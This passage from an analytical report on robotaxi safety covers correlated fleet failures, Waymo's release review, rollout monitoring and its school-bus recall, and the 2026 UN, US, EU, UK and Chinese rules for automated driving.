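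Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and said it would revise its emergency plans. Fewer confirmations should shorten queues, but they also remove a check at junctions where human drivers may not take turns as they should. Waymo's account includes no evidence that its cars cross as safely without that check, and the company needs such evidence.

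Faster answers might not have been enough to clear the streets. On the Stanford CIS website, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. An operator could answer requests from blocking cars first, apply one answer to every car at the same junction, and stop sending more cars into the area.

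### Cars that fail together

A hundred or more Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). They were roughly a tenth of the local fleet, which ForkLog puts at over 1,000 vehicles. The doors opened, but a traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. One passenger told a reporter it took her half an hour to reach customer service, so passenger support seems to have been overloaded too.

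Reuters (2026) reported that the cause was still under investigation on 1 April. Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems, according to EVMagz, though Baidu had not confirmed this. Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars often seek a minimal risk condition when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. If network problems were the cause, a similar rule may have contributed. The rule makes sense for one car, but it can let a single network fault stop every car that is waiting for an answer.

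Cars in a fleet share software, maps, servers and mobile networks, so their failures are correlated, meaning that when one car fails, others are more likely to fail as well. If *N* cars each have a probability *p* of stopping in a given hour, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the number that stop is:

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in any hour, the fleet averages one stop an hour. If the cars stop independently, the chance of 100 stopping in the same hour is effectively zero.

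Now suppose that half of those stops come from a server fault that occurs about once every 200 hours, or roughly every eight days, and stops 100 cars each time. The average is still one stop an hour, and the correlation between any two cars is only about 0.05, but the variance is 50 times larger. A risk estimate that multiplies one car's failure rate by the size of the fleet gives the correct average but doesn't account for these hundred-car stops.

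Correlation also makes a trouble-free month weaker evidence of reliability, because the shared fault may not have occurred that month. With these figures, observing 1,000 cars for an hour gives about as much information about the average rate of stops as observing 20 independent cars for an hour.

A hundred stops at once can also do more harm than a hundred separate ones, because the cars share a limited amount of help. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to recover a car, they can clear a single stop quickly but would need more than three hours to clear a hundred, and longer if the stopped cars block their way. To estimate this risk, an operator can list everything its cars share and work out how many would stop, and where, if each item failed at rush hour. It can then check the estimate on a closed site by cutting the network connection to a group of cars and seeing whether they can still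 get out of the traffic lane.

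## Deciding on a release and watching it in service

Before a company sends new software to its whole fleet, it has to decide whether the release is ready, and afterwards it has to find out quickly whether that decision was right. In *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo describes the readiness review it carries out before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and changes of vehicle.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

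Waymo's own staff wrote the most detailed public account of such a review. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria, six on how the car will drive and six on whether the company has done its safety work.

| Subject | Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car avoids or softens collisions that others start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
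| Driving | Predicted collision risk | How its expected crash rate, at each level of severity, compares with that of human drivers |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often it stops, slows down or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Driving | Rules of the road | How often it breaks traffic law |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | How it behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
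| Driving | High severity | How it handles situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Safety work | System safety | Whether analysts have looked for hazards across the whole service and engineers have reduced the serious ones |
| Safety work | Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed and reduced the risk of attacks |
| Safety work | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement, and how much risk any failures leave |
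| Safety work | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly do |
| Safety work | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every risk above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Safety work | Field safety | Whether the company can spot new dangers in service and restrict or suspend driving |

The driving criteria rely heavily on prediction because the release has not yet carried passengers. Waymo, for example, predicts the crash rate by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out.

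Some criteria conflict. A car that waits longer whenever it is unsure will break fewer traffic laws but delay more people. Waymo's reviewers weigh the results together rather than adding them into one score. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although Favarò and colleagues say a single event has blocked a release in the past. This flexibility is reasonable when the measures are so different, but it lets a company excuse a poor result on traffic law by pointing to a good one on collisions.

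### Who decides, and what stays private

Each method has an owner, who proposes targets for it, oversees the tests and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews those reports and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

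The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding driving in dense fog, capping the fleet's total mileage, allowing fewer miles in one city than another, or spreading the installation over a longer period. For example, if rain in two cities is within the release's limits but one city gets much more of it, the board can allow fewer miles there.

These decisions matter more because a state permit can be very broad. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, describes the ODD that the state's DMV approved in November 2025. That ODD covers every type of road, every speed limit and all weather except widespread snow or ice. Within those limits, Waymo largely decided for itself when its cars were ready for a particular freeway or storm, until the DMV barred them from freeways a year later.

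Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many traffic violations or stranded cars Waymo considers acceptable. Waymo only partly meets Koopman's request that companies state their criteria in advance, because it sets targets beforehand but the public cannot check the results against them.

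Other developers also combine measurements with judgement. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no single criterion for deciding that a system had been tested enough. One participant stressed how hard it is to know how much road driving is enough.

Aurora has published the structure of its safety case for driverless trucks. It divides the main claim into five: that the trucks drive proficiently, that they stay safe when something fails, that the company finds and corrects safety problems, that the trucks can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Before its 2025 launch, Aurora also told investors the weighted share of claims it had completed for its first route. This let outsiders follow its progress, but a case that is 99 percent complete may still lack the claim that matters most. Aurora's structure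 is more useful for seeing what a company has to prove, and Waymo's paper for seeing who makes the release decision.

BMW has described how it released a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that its examples are not fully realistic, particularly in their numbers, so BMW's real limits also remain private.

### From a code change to the whole fleet

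When engineers change how the software predicts what other drivers will do, they first run regression tests, which repeat scenarios that earlier releases have faced, to find anything that has got worse. The total number of failures can fall even when the change causes new ones. If the old release failed 1,000 of 100,000 scenarios and the new one fails 800, it may have fixed 500 failures and introduced 300. Engineers need to examine those 300 before they conclude that the new release is better.

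They then run the new software on recordings of real drives and look for moments when it would have acted differently. Most differences will be harmless, such as braking slightly earlier for a red light. If a difference would have affected other road users, the engineers rerun the scene in a simulator where those road users react.

Next, safety drivers test the release on public roads, where there may be situations that the simulator leaves out. If that goes well, the company installs it on a few driverless cars and gradually adds more. One participant in *In the Driver's Seat* described release phases with a mileage target for each. Waymo plans the phases for each release in advance and monitors the cars more closely at first.

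A small first phase can catch only common problems. If Waymo put a release on 5 percent of its fleet for a week, those cars would drive about 200,000 miles. At Waymo's usual rate, they would have 0.13 injury crashes on average. Even if the release doubled that rate, there would be about a three in four chance of seeing none.

Near misses and hard braking give an earlier warning because they happen more often. Suppose the cars normally brake hard once every 1,000 miles, or 200 times in that week. Chance would typically move the count by about 14, so a rise to 250 would be a clear sign that something had changed. The change could be for the better if the new software brakes for dangers that the old software missed, so staff have to watch the recordings to find out.

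If the change is bad, the company can roll the cars back to the previous release. This is quick only if that release is ready to install and engineers have tested it with the current maps. Rolling back doesn't help when the previous release has the same fault or can't drive in an area that the new one added. The operator then has to restrict the service, as Waymo did with freeway driving.

### Which evidence survives a change

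Repeating every test for every release would be slow and often pointless, because some results, such as how often people step into the road, don't depend on the software. The table is a rough guide to which results a developer can keep from earlier releases.

| Evidence | New software | New city | New vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each scenario occurs | Mostly keep | Measure again | Mostly keep |
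| Crash rate of local human drivers | Keep | Replace | Keep |
| Brake and steering tests | Keep if the control software is unchanged | Keep, but add local hills and surfaces | Repeat |
| Recorded sensor data | Keep and replay | Keep, but add local recordings | Check against the new sensors |
| Simulation results | Run again | Run again with local scenarios | Run again with the new vehicle |
| The fleet's crash record | Supporting evidence only | Supporting evidence only | Supporting evidence only |

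Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo combines tests of the new release with service data from earlier releases that remain "behaviorally relevant". How much Waymo relies on the older data depends on how much has changed, but they give no rule for this. A major change to the vehicle or its sensors, as with Waymo's new Ojai, may bring extra reviews. The DMV approved the same ODD for the Ojai as for the older Jaguar.

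Engineers usually decide what to retest by tracing the effects of a change through the software. Listing only the parts whose code they edited is not enough, because a change in one part can affect others. If the prediction software starts to produce different output, every part that uses that output may behave differently, including parts whose code has not changed for years.

### Linking a claim to a measurement

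Once a release is in service, safety performance indicators show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Some claims are hard to measure directly. For example, a car cannot count the pedestrians it fails to detect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests substitutes, such as the perception model's uncertainty, along with the weather, the time of day and the car's speed.

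Traffic violations, such as failing to stop for a school bus, are easier to count. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and drivers generally have to wait until the children have finished.

| Part of the indicator | Example (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car illegally passes a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters |
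| Measurement | Illegal passes, in a fleet that has 2,000 such encounters a week |
| Threshold | Three passes within four weeks |
| Action | Halt the rollout, keep cars away from bus stops at school hours, find the cause, and then change the software or the claim |

If the claim is true, the fleet should average 0.8 passes in four weeks, and chance would produce three or more about 5 percent of the time. If a new release raised the rate to one in 1,000, the fleet would average two passes a week and have roughly a three in four chance of reaching the threshold within two weeks. If one pass in 500 injured a child, an operator that watched only for injuries would wait nearly five years on average for the first injury.

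A threshold set this way also produces false alarms. An operator with 100 such indicators could expect about five false alarms in any four-week period, so it shouldn't halt the whole service for each one. But a single pass with a child in the road justifies immediate action, whatever the rate.

The operator also needs to check for illegal passes independently of the car's software, which won't record one if it doesn't recognise that a school bus is signalling. Cameras on the buses, complaints from schools and spot checks of the cars' recordings can all reveal passes that the software missed.

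### The school-bus recall

In 2025, Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which is the source for most of the 2025 dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a new software release, which it deploys broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta; Waymo dates its first known case of the fault to the same day |
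| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymos pass two more school buses in Austin |
| 25 March | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin |
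| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query, which examines whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta case. The driverless car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

Waymo traced the fault to a feature that stops its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature predated the August release, but that release changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path. Tests of the feature from before the release therefore no longer showed how it would behave.

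A limited rollout would probably have missed this. With the invented figures above, 5 percent of the fleet would have about 100 encounters in a week, so a fault that caused one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters would most likely not appear.

Waymo's monitoring found the problem in October, when engineers noticed that the rate of illegal passes had risen. The company completed its fix 56 days after the first known case. That is fairly quick for a fault caused by two parts of the software interacting, but the cars kept encountering school buses in the meantime. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes. In one, the car went by while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

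The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, just over eight hours a day. The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo declined (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). A full stop would have been costly, but Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus stops at those hours. It could also have considered rolling back to the release before August. Its recall filing mentions neither option.

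### Whether the fix worked

Early signs suggested that the August release was not the only cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in Atlanta since May, so at least one probably came before the release. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but by 1 December it had received 20 from Austin's school district alone, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). If both counts are right, Waymo's explanation does not account for at least eight citations.

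The Austin district reported five more passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, since installation lasted until 17 November, but Wilkins cites at least one violation after that date.

The pass on 12 January had a different cause, the remote assistant's mistake mentioned earlier. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Correcting the feature for priority vehicles could not have prevented this pass.

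Five human-driven vehicles also passed that bus. This makes Waymo's claim that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers more plausible but less impressive. The company said in January that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week (quoted in Education Week, 2026). To check whether the cars do better, an outsider would need the number of illegal passes among those encounters and a comparable figure for human drivers.

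The Talk1370 report *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* says children were boarding the bus when the Waymo passed it on 25 March. In November, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened the recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The agency has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

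The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 25 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 70 percent. But the cars would still have been passing school buses, which the recall was supposed to prevent.

The Straits Times reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between then and the query. At the 2025 rate of about 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have had about 30 in that time. The lack of citations is therefore good evidence of a large improvement, provided that the authorities were still looking for violations and issuing citations as before. Some violations may have gone uncited, as Waymo's first known case of the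 fault did. The lack of citations also doesn't show that the November fix was enough, because the known passes continued until March and Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour.

Waymo's diagnosis in November may well have been correct, but it explained only one way a car could illegally pass a school bus. To verify a fix, a developer should replay every known violation, including those that don't fit the diagnosis, and then vary the position of the bus, the traffic and the children. It should also test remote assistants in the same situations, and test what the car does when they answer wrongly.

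The developer also has to decide beforehand how much driving will count as proof. In the invented fleet, showing a rate below one pass in 10,000 encounters would take 30,000 encounters without a pass, or 15 weeks of school. Waymo claimed better-than-human performance by 5 December, less than three weeks after it finished installing the fix. In that time, even with no passes, the invented fleet would have had only enough encounters to rule out a rate above about one in 1,700. Austin had already recorded a pass.

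## What regulators require before deployment

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes, and the agency steps in later if it finds a defect. Waymo therefore did not need federal permission to install its school-bus fix, or the release that it says introduced the fault. In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan also approves vehicles in advance.

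The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A robotaxi's maker therefore self-certifies features such as its brakes, lights and crash protection, but not its driving behavior, for example whether it stops for a school bus. Federal regulators address driving behavior mainly through recalls, which usually come after a fault has appeared on the road.

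Approval before sale can stop a bad design earlier, but it might not have stopped the school-bus fault. That fault arose when a new release changed how an older feature behaved, possibly years after an authority would have finished its first review. A regulator that approves driving software in advance also needs a way to deal with later changes.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It held two votes on the same requirements because the main car-making countries belong to different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, says that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 treaty took part in one vote and unanimously backed what is now UN Regulation 185. That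 treaty lets manufacturers sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks.

The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that adopted the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force as of early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's members on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take 13 of the 62 members, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027, though any member can still opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it would take effect about one month after the vote, which does not fit this procedure.

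The Global Technical Regulation is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vote formally establishes the text, and each country then decides how much of it to put into national law. A country that cannot adopt it has to explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy it into its own rules.

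Neither text by itself permits driverless cars on the road, because countries still have to issue their own approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore be allowed to sell a vehicle in a country that does not yet let it operate without a driver.

The rules apply to Level 3 systems and above. Regulation 185 covers vehicles from cars, buses and trucks down to light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

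### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development through service, with regular internal and outside audits. Uber's programme in Tempe, which had no formal safety plan, would have failed this requirement. The manufacturer must also write a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road driving. It must show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations or more tests if the evidence is not convincing. UN Regulations 155 and 156 still cover cybersecurity and software updates.

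Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-relevant events and revise its list of hazards based on what it learns. The vehicles must also record safety data that investigators can retrieve through an electronic interface. These records could make regulators less dependent on what a company chooses to show them. After Cruise's crash in October 2023, officials at first had to rely on a video that Cruise's staff played over poor internet connections.

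Regulators and companies disagree about which events are worth reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, criticised the draft for counting any injury that needs "medical attention". It argued that this could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. It also objected to counting every crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow, since minor damage to a sensor can immobilise an automated car.

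The complaints about wasted effort are reasonable, but regulators also need reports of dangerous behaviour that happened to cause no harm. Reports limited to injuries and wrecked cars would have missed the Waymos that entered closed freeway lanes.

The European Commission has tested some early warning signs on recordings of human driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure rates a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alerts from such a measure would still be false. Software may also get into dangerous situations in ways that human drivers don't.

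The January draft would require a car to respond to a collision by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The Cruise car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had followed this rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States. A car stopped in a fast lane at night would be in danger while it waited. Koopman suggests that the car wait until it has located everyone nearby, which would protect a trapped pedestrian without always leaving the car there until help arrives.

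### The competent and careful driver

The draft requires an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but sets no reaction time or crash rate for this driver. The text proposed for the accompanying guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the idea. The manufacturer can simulate a reference driver, judge particular behaviours or combine several methods, and the guidance would not treat any method as better by default.

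Whether a car passes can depend on the method used to judge it. Waymo says its robotaxi did better than a model driver who approached a school in Santa Monica at the same speed. But a model driver who approached more slowly could have stopped in time, and the robotaxi would have failed by that standard.

Crash statistics could again give a different answer, because the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, who are neither competent nor careful. A manufacturer that can choose its method will be tempted to use the one that suits its car. An authority could reduce that temptation by asking for results from two methods and an explanation of any difference between them.

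The guidance will probably come after the regulation it explains. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date for the guidance, so some manufacturers may apply for approval before it is final.

The drafts deliberately set few numerical limits. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. One reason to avoid a universal limit is that roads differ. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A limit of 3 would allow robotaxis in Phoenix about 50 percent more injury crashes per mile than human drivers there, but require robotaxis in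 San Francisco to have fewer than half as many as human drivers.

A regulator could instead tie the limit to local drivers' injury-crash rate. But by the 3/*n* rule, a newcomer would then have to drive about 1.5 million miles without an injury crash before it was allowed to carry passengers, to show that it met the limit in Phoenix.

Requirements without numbers are harder to check. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Broad definitions can also make it unclear what a requirement covers. When the group Sentient Futures proposed that "other road user" should include animals, some experts questioned whether an automated driving system would then have to respond to insects.

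### California's permits

California regulates driverless cars more closely than the federal government does. Under the state DMV's rules of 28 April 2026, a company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy its vehicles. It must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones.

These distances show that a company has some experience, but they are far too short to show that its vehicles are safe. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a particular kind of event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about one event per 16,700 miles. For a truck that drives 500,000 miles without one, the bound is about one per 167,000 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers works out to about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles across its five areas. A robotaxi with five times that rate would still have a 39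 percent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

The 50,000-mile requirement would catch very bad software. Autoware, which crashed about three times per thousand miles in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, would crash about 150 times over that distance. However, a safety driver would prevent many of those crashes by taking over, so the DMV would also have to look at why the driver intervened. The requirement mainly burdens newcomers. Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours, while ten test cars that each cover 100 miles a day need 50 days.

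The company also has to give the DMV a description of its safety case, though not all the evidence behind it. A description is short enough for officials to read and keeps commercially sensitive test data out of the department's files, but it can omit important details. In the earlier pedestrian example, a company could truthfully say it had tested for people stepping out from behind parked vehicles without mentioning that every dummy was adult-sized. The description is most useful if officials use it to decide which evidence to request.

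Industry objections did help to change another part of the rules, the reporting of takeovers by test drivers, which now covers only system failures.

The new rules also let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car commits a violation, since there is no driver to ticket. These notices give the DMV a record of violations that does not depend on the car's software detecting them, though police will see only some violations.

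The DMV can also restrict part of a company's service. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars keep driving on city streets, whereas in 2023 it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. The narrower power should make early action easier, because an official who can only shut down a whole service may wait for stronger evidence, perhaps until someone is hurt.

### Where national rules stand in late 2026

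| Place | What has to happen before deployment | Recent or planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle; nobody has to approve how the ADS drives | NHTSA is revising vehicle standards and voluntary guidance |
| California | The DMV grants permits in three stages | Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 |
| European Union | An authority approves the type of vehicle and its ADS | Existing rules date from 2022; Regulation 185 is likely to follow |
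| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In 2025, ministers planned full implementation for late 2027 |
| China | Vehicles will have to meet a mandatory national standard | Applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

NHTSA has concentrated on existing rules that get in the way of driverless designs. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal to change the 1995 brake standard for light vehicles, which does not allow for cars without a brake pedal. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency also asks for comments on interim guidance about exemptions for commercial deployment.

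The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme it proposed in January 2025 to evaluate companies' automated vehicles. Removing a pedal requirement makes sense for a car with no human driver, but it doesn't show whether the software drives well.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving systems. The new version may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and work zones. NHTSA is accepting comments until 31 July 2027, so it is unlikely to complete the guidance before then.

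In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. Depending on its final wording, the act could override parts of California's permit system. That would simplify matters for companies, but it could weaken oversight if the federal rules required less evidence than California does now.

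The European Union already approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 90 million for American drivers. Demonstrating that rate from road driving alone would take 750 million miles without a death, so a manufacturer has to rely mainly on other evidence. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system, after which manufacturers would need approval under that regulation to sell vehicles at Level 3 or above.

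Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall through their use. A fleet could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful and competent one. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small driverless taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 and implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

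China's standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Levels 3 and 4. China's representative told the UN working group that the standard builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation but adds more detailed provisions. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car whose driver does not take over must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An inspector can test these requirements on a track more easily than a general duty to stop safely.

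### Case-by-case argument or fixed tests

American carmakers would like more testable rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the Global Technical Regulation but objected to turning much of it into federal standards. American law requires those standards to be objective because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must be able to tell whether they comply. There is no agreed test of whether a car drives like a competent and careful person. The Alliance also argues that rules about a company's internal processes do not guarantee a minimum level of performance, and that their results depend on the judgement of whoever applies them.

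Fixed tests are easier to enforce than safety cases. If a rule allows 35 metres to stop and the car takes 40, the car fails. An official who doubts a safety case has to explain what is wrong with an argument that the company may have spent years preparing. Fixed tests also treat companies equally and tell them when they have done enough. The Alliance complains that the UN draft never defines "sufficient" validation, but goes into such detail about simulators that it covers the qualifications of individual staff.

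But the Alliance's preferred standard, "unreasonable risk", is no easier to measure than the absolute duties it would replace, such as never causing a collision. That standard is fairer to manufacturers, since no car can avoid every collision. The Alliance accepts that objective metrics still need research, so a regulator that insisted on them now would have to leave much of the driving task without rules.

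A fixed list of tests can also miss dangerous situations. Autoware, for example, would have passed if the tests had included only pedestrians at crosswalks, but in simulation it usually hit the pedestrian who crossed elsewhere. Once a list is public, engineers can tune their software to it. A company that has to write a safety case must at least explain why its tests cover the roads where its cars will drive.

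That explanation is useful only if someone can judge it. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of real situations. The concern is legitimate, even though the Alliance's members would prefer less outside review. A reviewer may need to understand machine learning, simulation, statistics and vehicle engineering well enough to notice what a company has left out. No authority has yet approved a vehicle under Regulation 185, so there is no record of how well authorities do this.

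Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer can choose where to apply for approval and other countries then accept the result, which makes the weakest authority more important. Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for authorities' competence also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles, and Britain's representative replied that they applied only to those granting approval. Small countries therefore do not have to build teams of specialists, but they rely on reviewers they did not choose.

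A workshop where governments compare approaches to applying the new rules first met on 15 October, with co-chairs from Canada, France and Japan. Its secretaries come from OICA, the international carmakers' organisation, and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies. Both bring practical knowledge, but carmakers have an interest in lighter reviews, while inspection companies have an interest in more reviews.

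British officials have raised the possibility of approving an ADS separately from the vehicle. If several carmakers bought the same system, one expert team could examine it once for all of them. But a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it would be less clear who was legally responsible. The system would still need tests in each vehicle, because sensors and brakes would differ between vehicles.

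End-to-end systems will make reviews harder. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, since it is difficult to see why a single large network made a decision or to find the cause of a crash. Developers can explain less of such a system's internal reasoning, so its safety case has to depend more on how the car behaves in tests.

An authority can make those tests more demanding without matching the developer's expertise. The draft Global Technical Regulation already lets officials ask for further demonstrations, so they could read the safety case, find a claim that looks weak and choose a test the company has not seen. In the pedestrian example, a reviewer would only have to ask for a child-sized dummy and a parked van.
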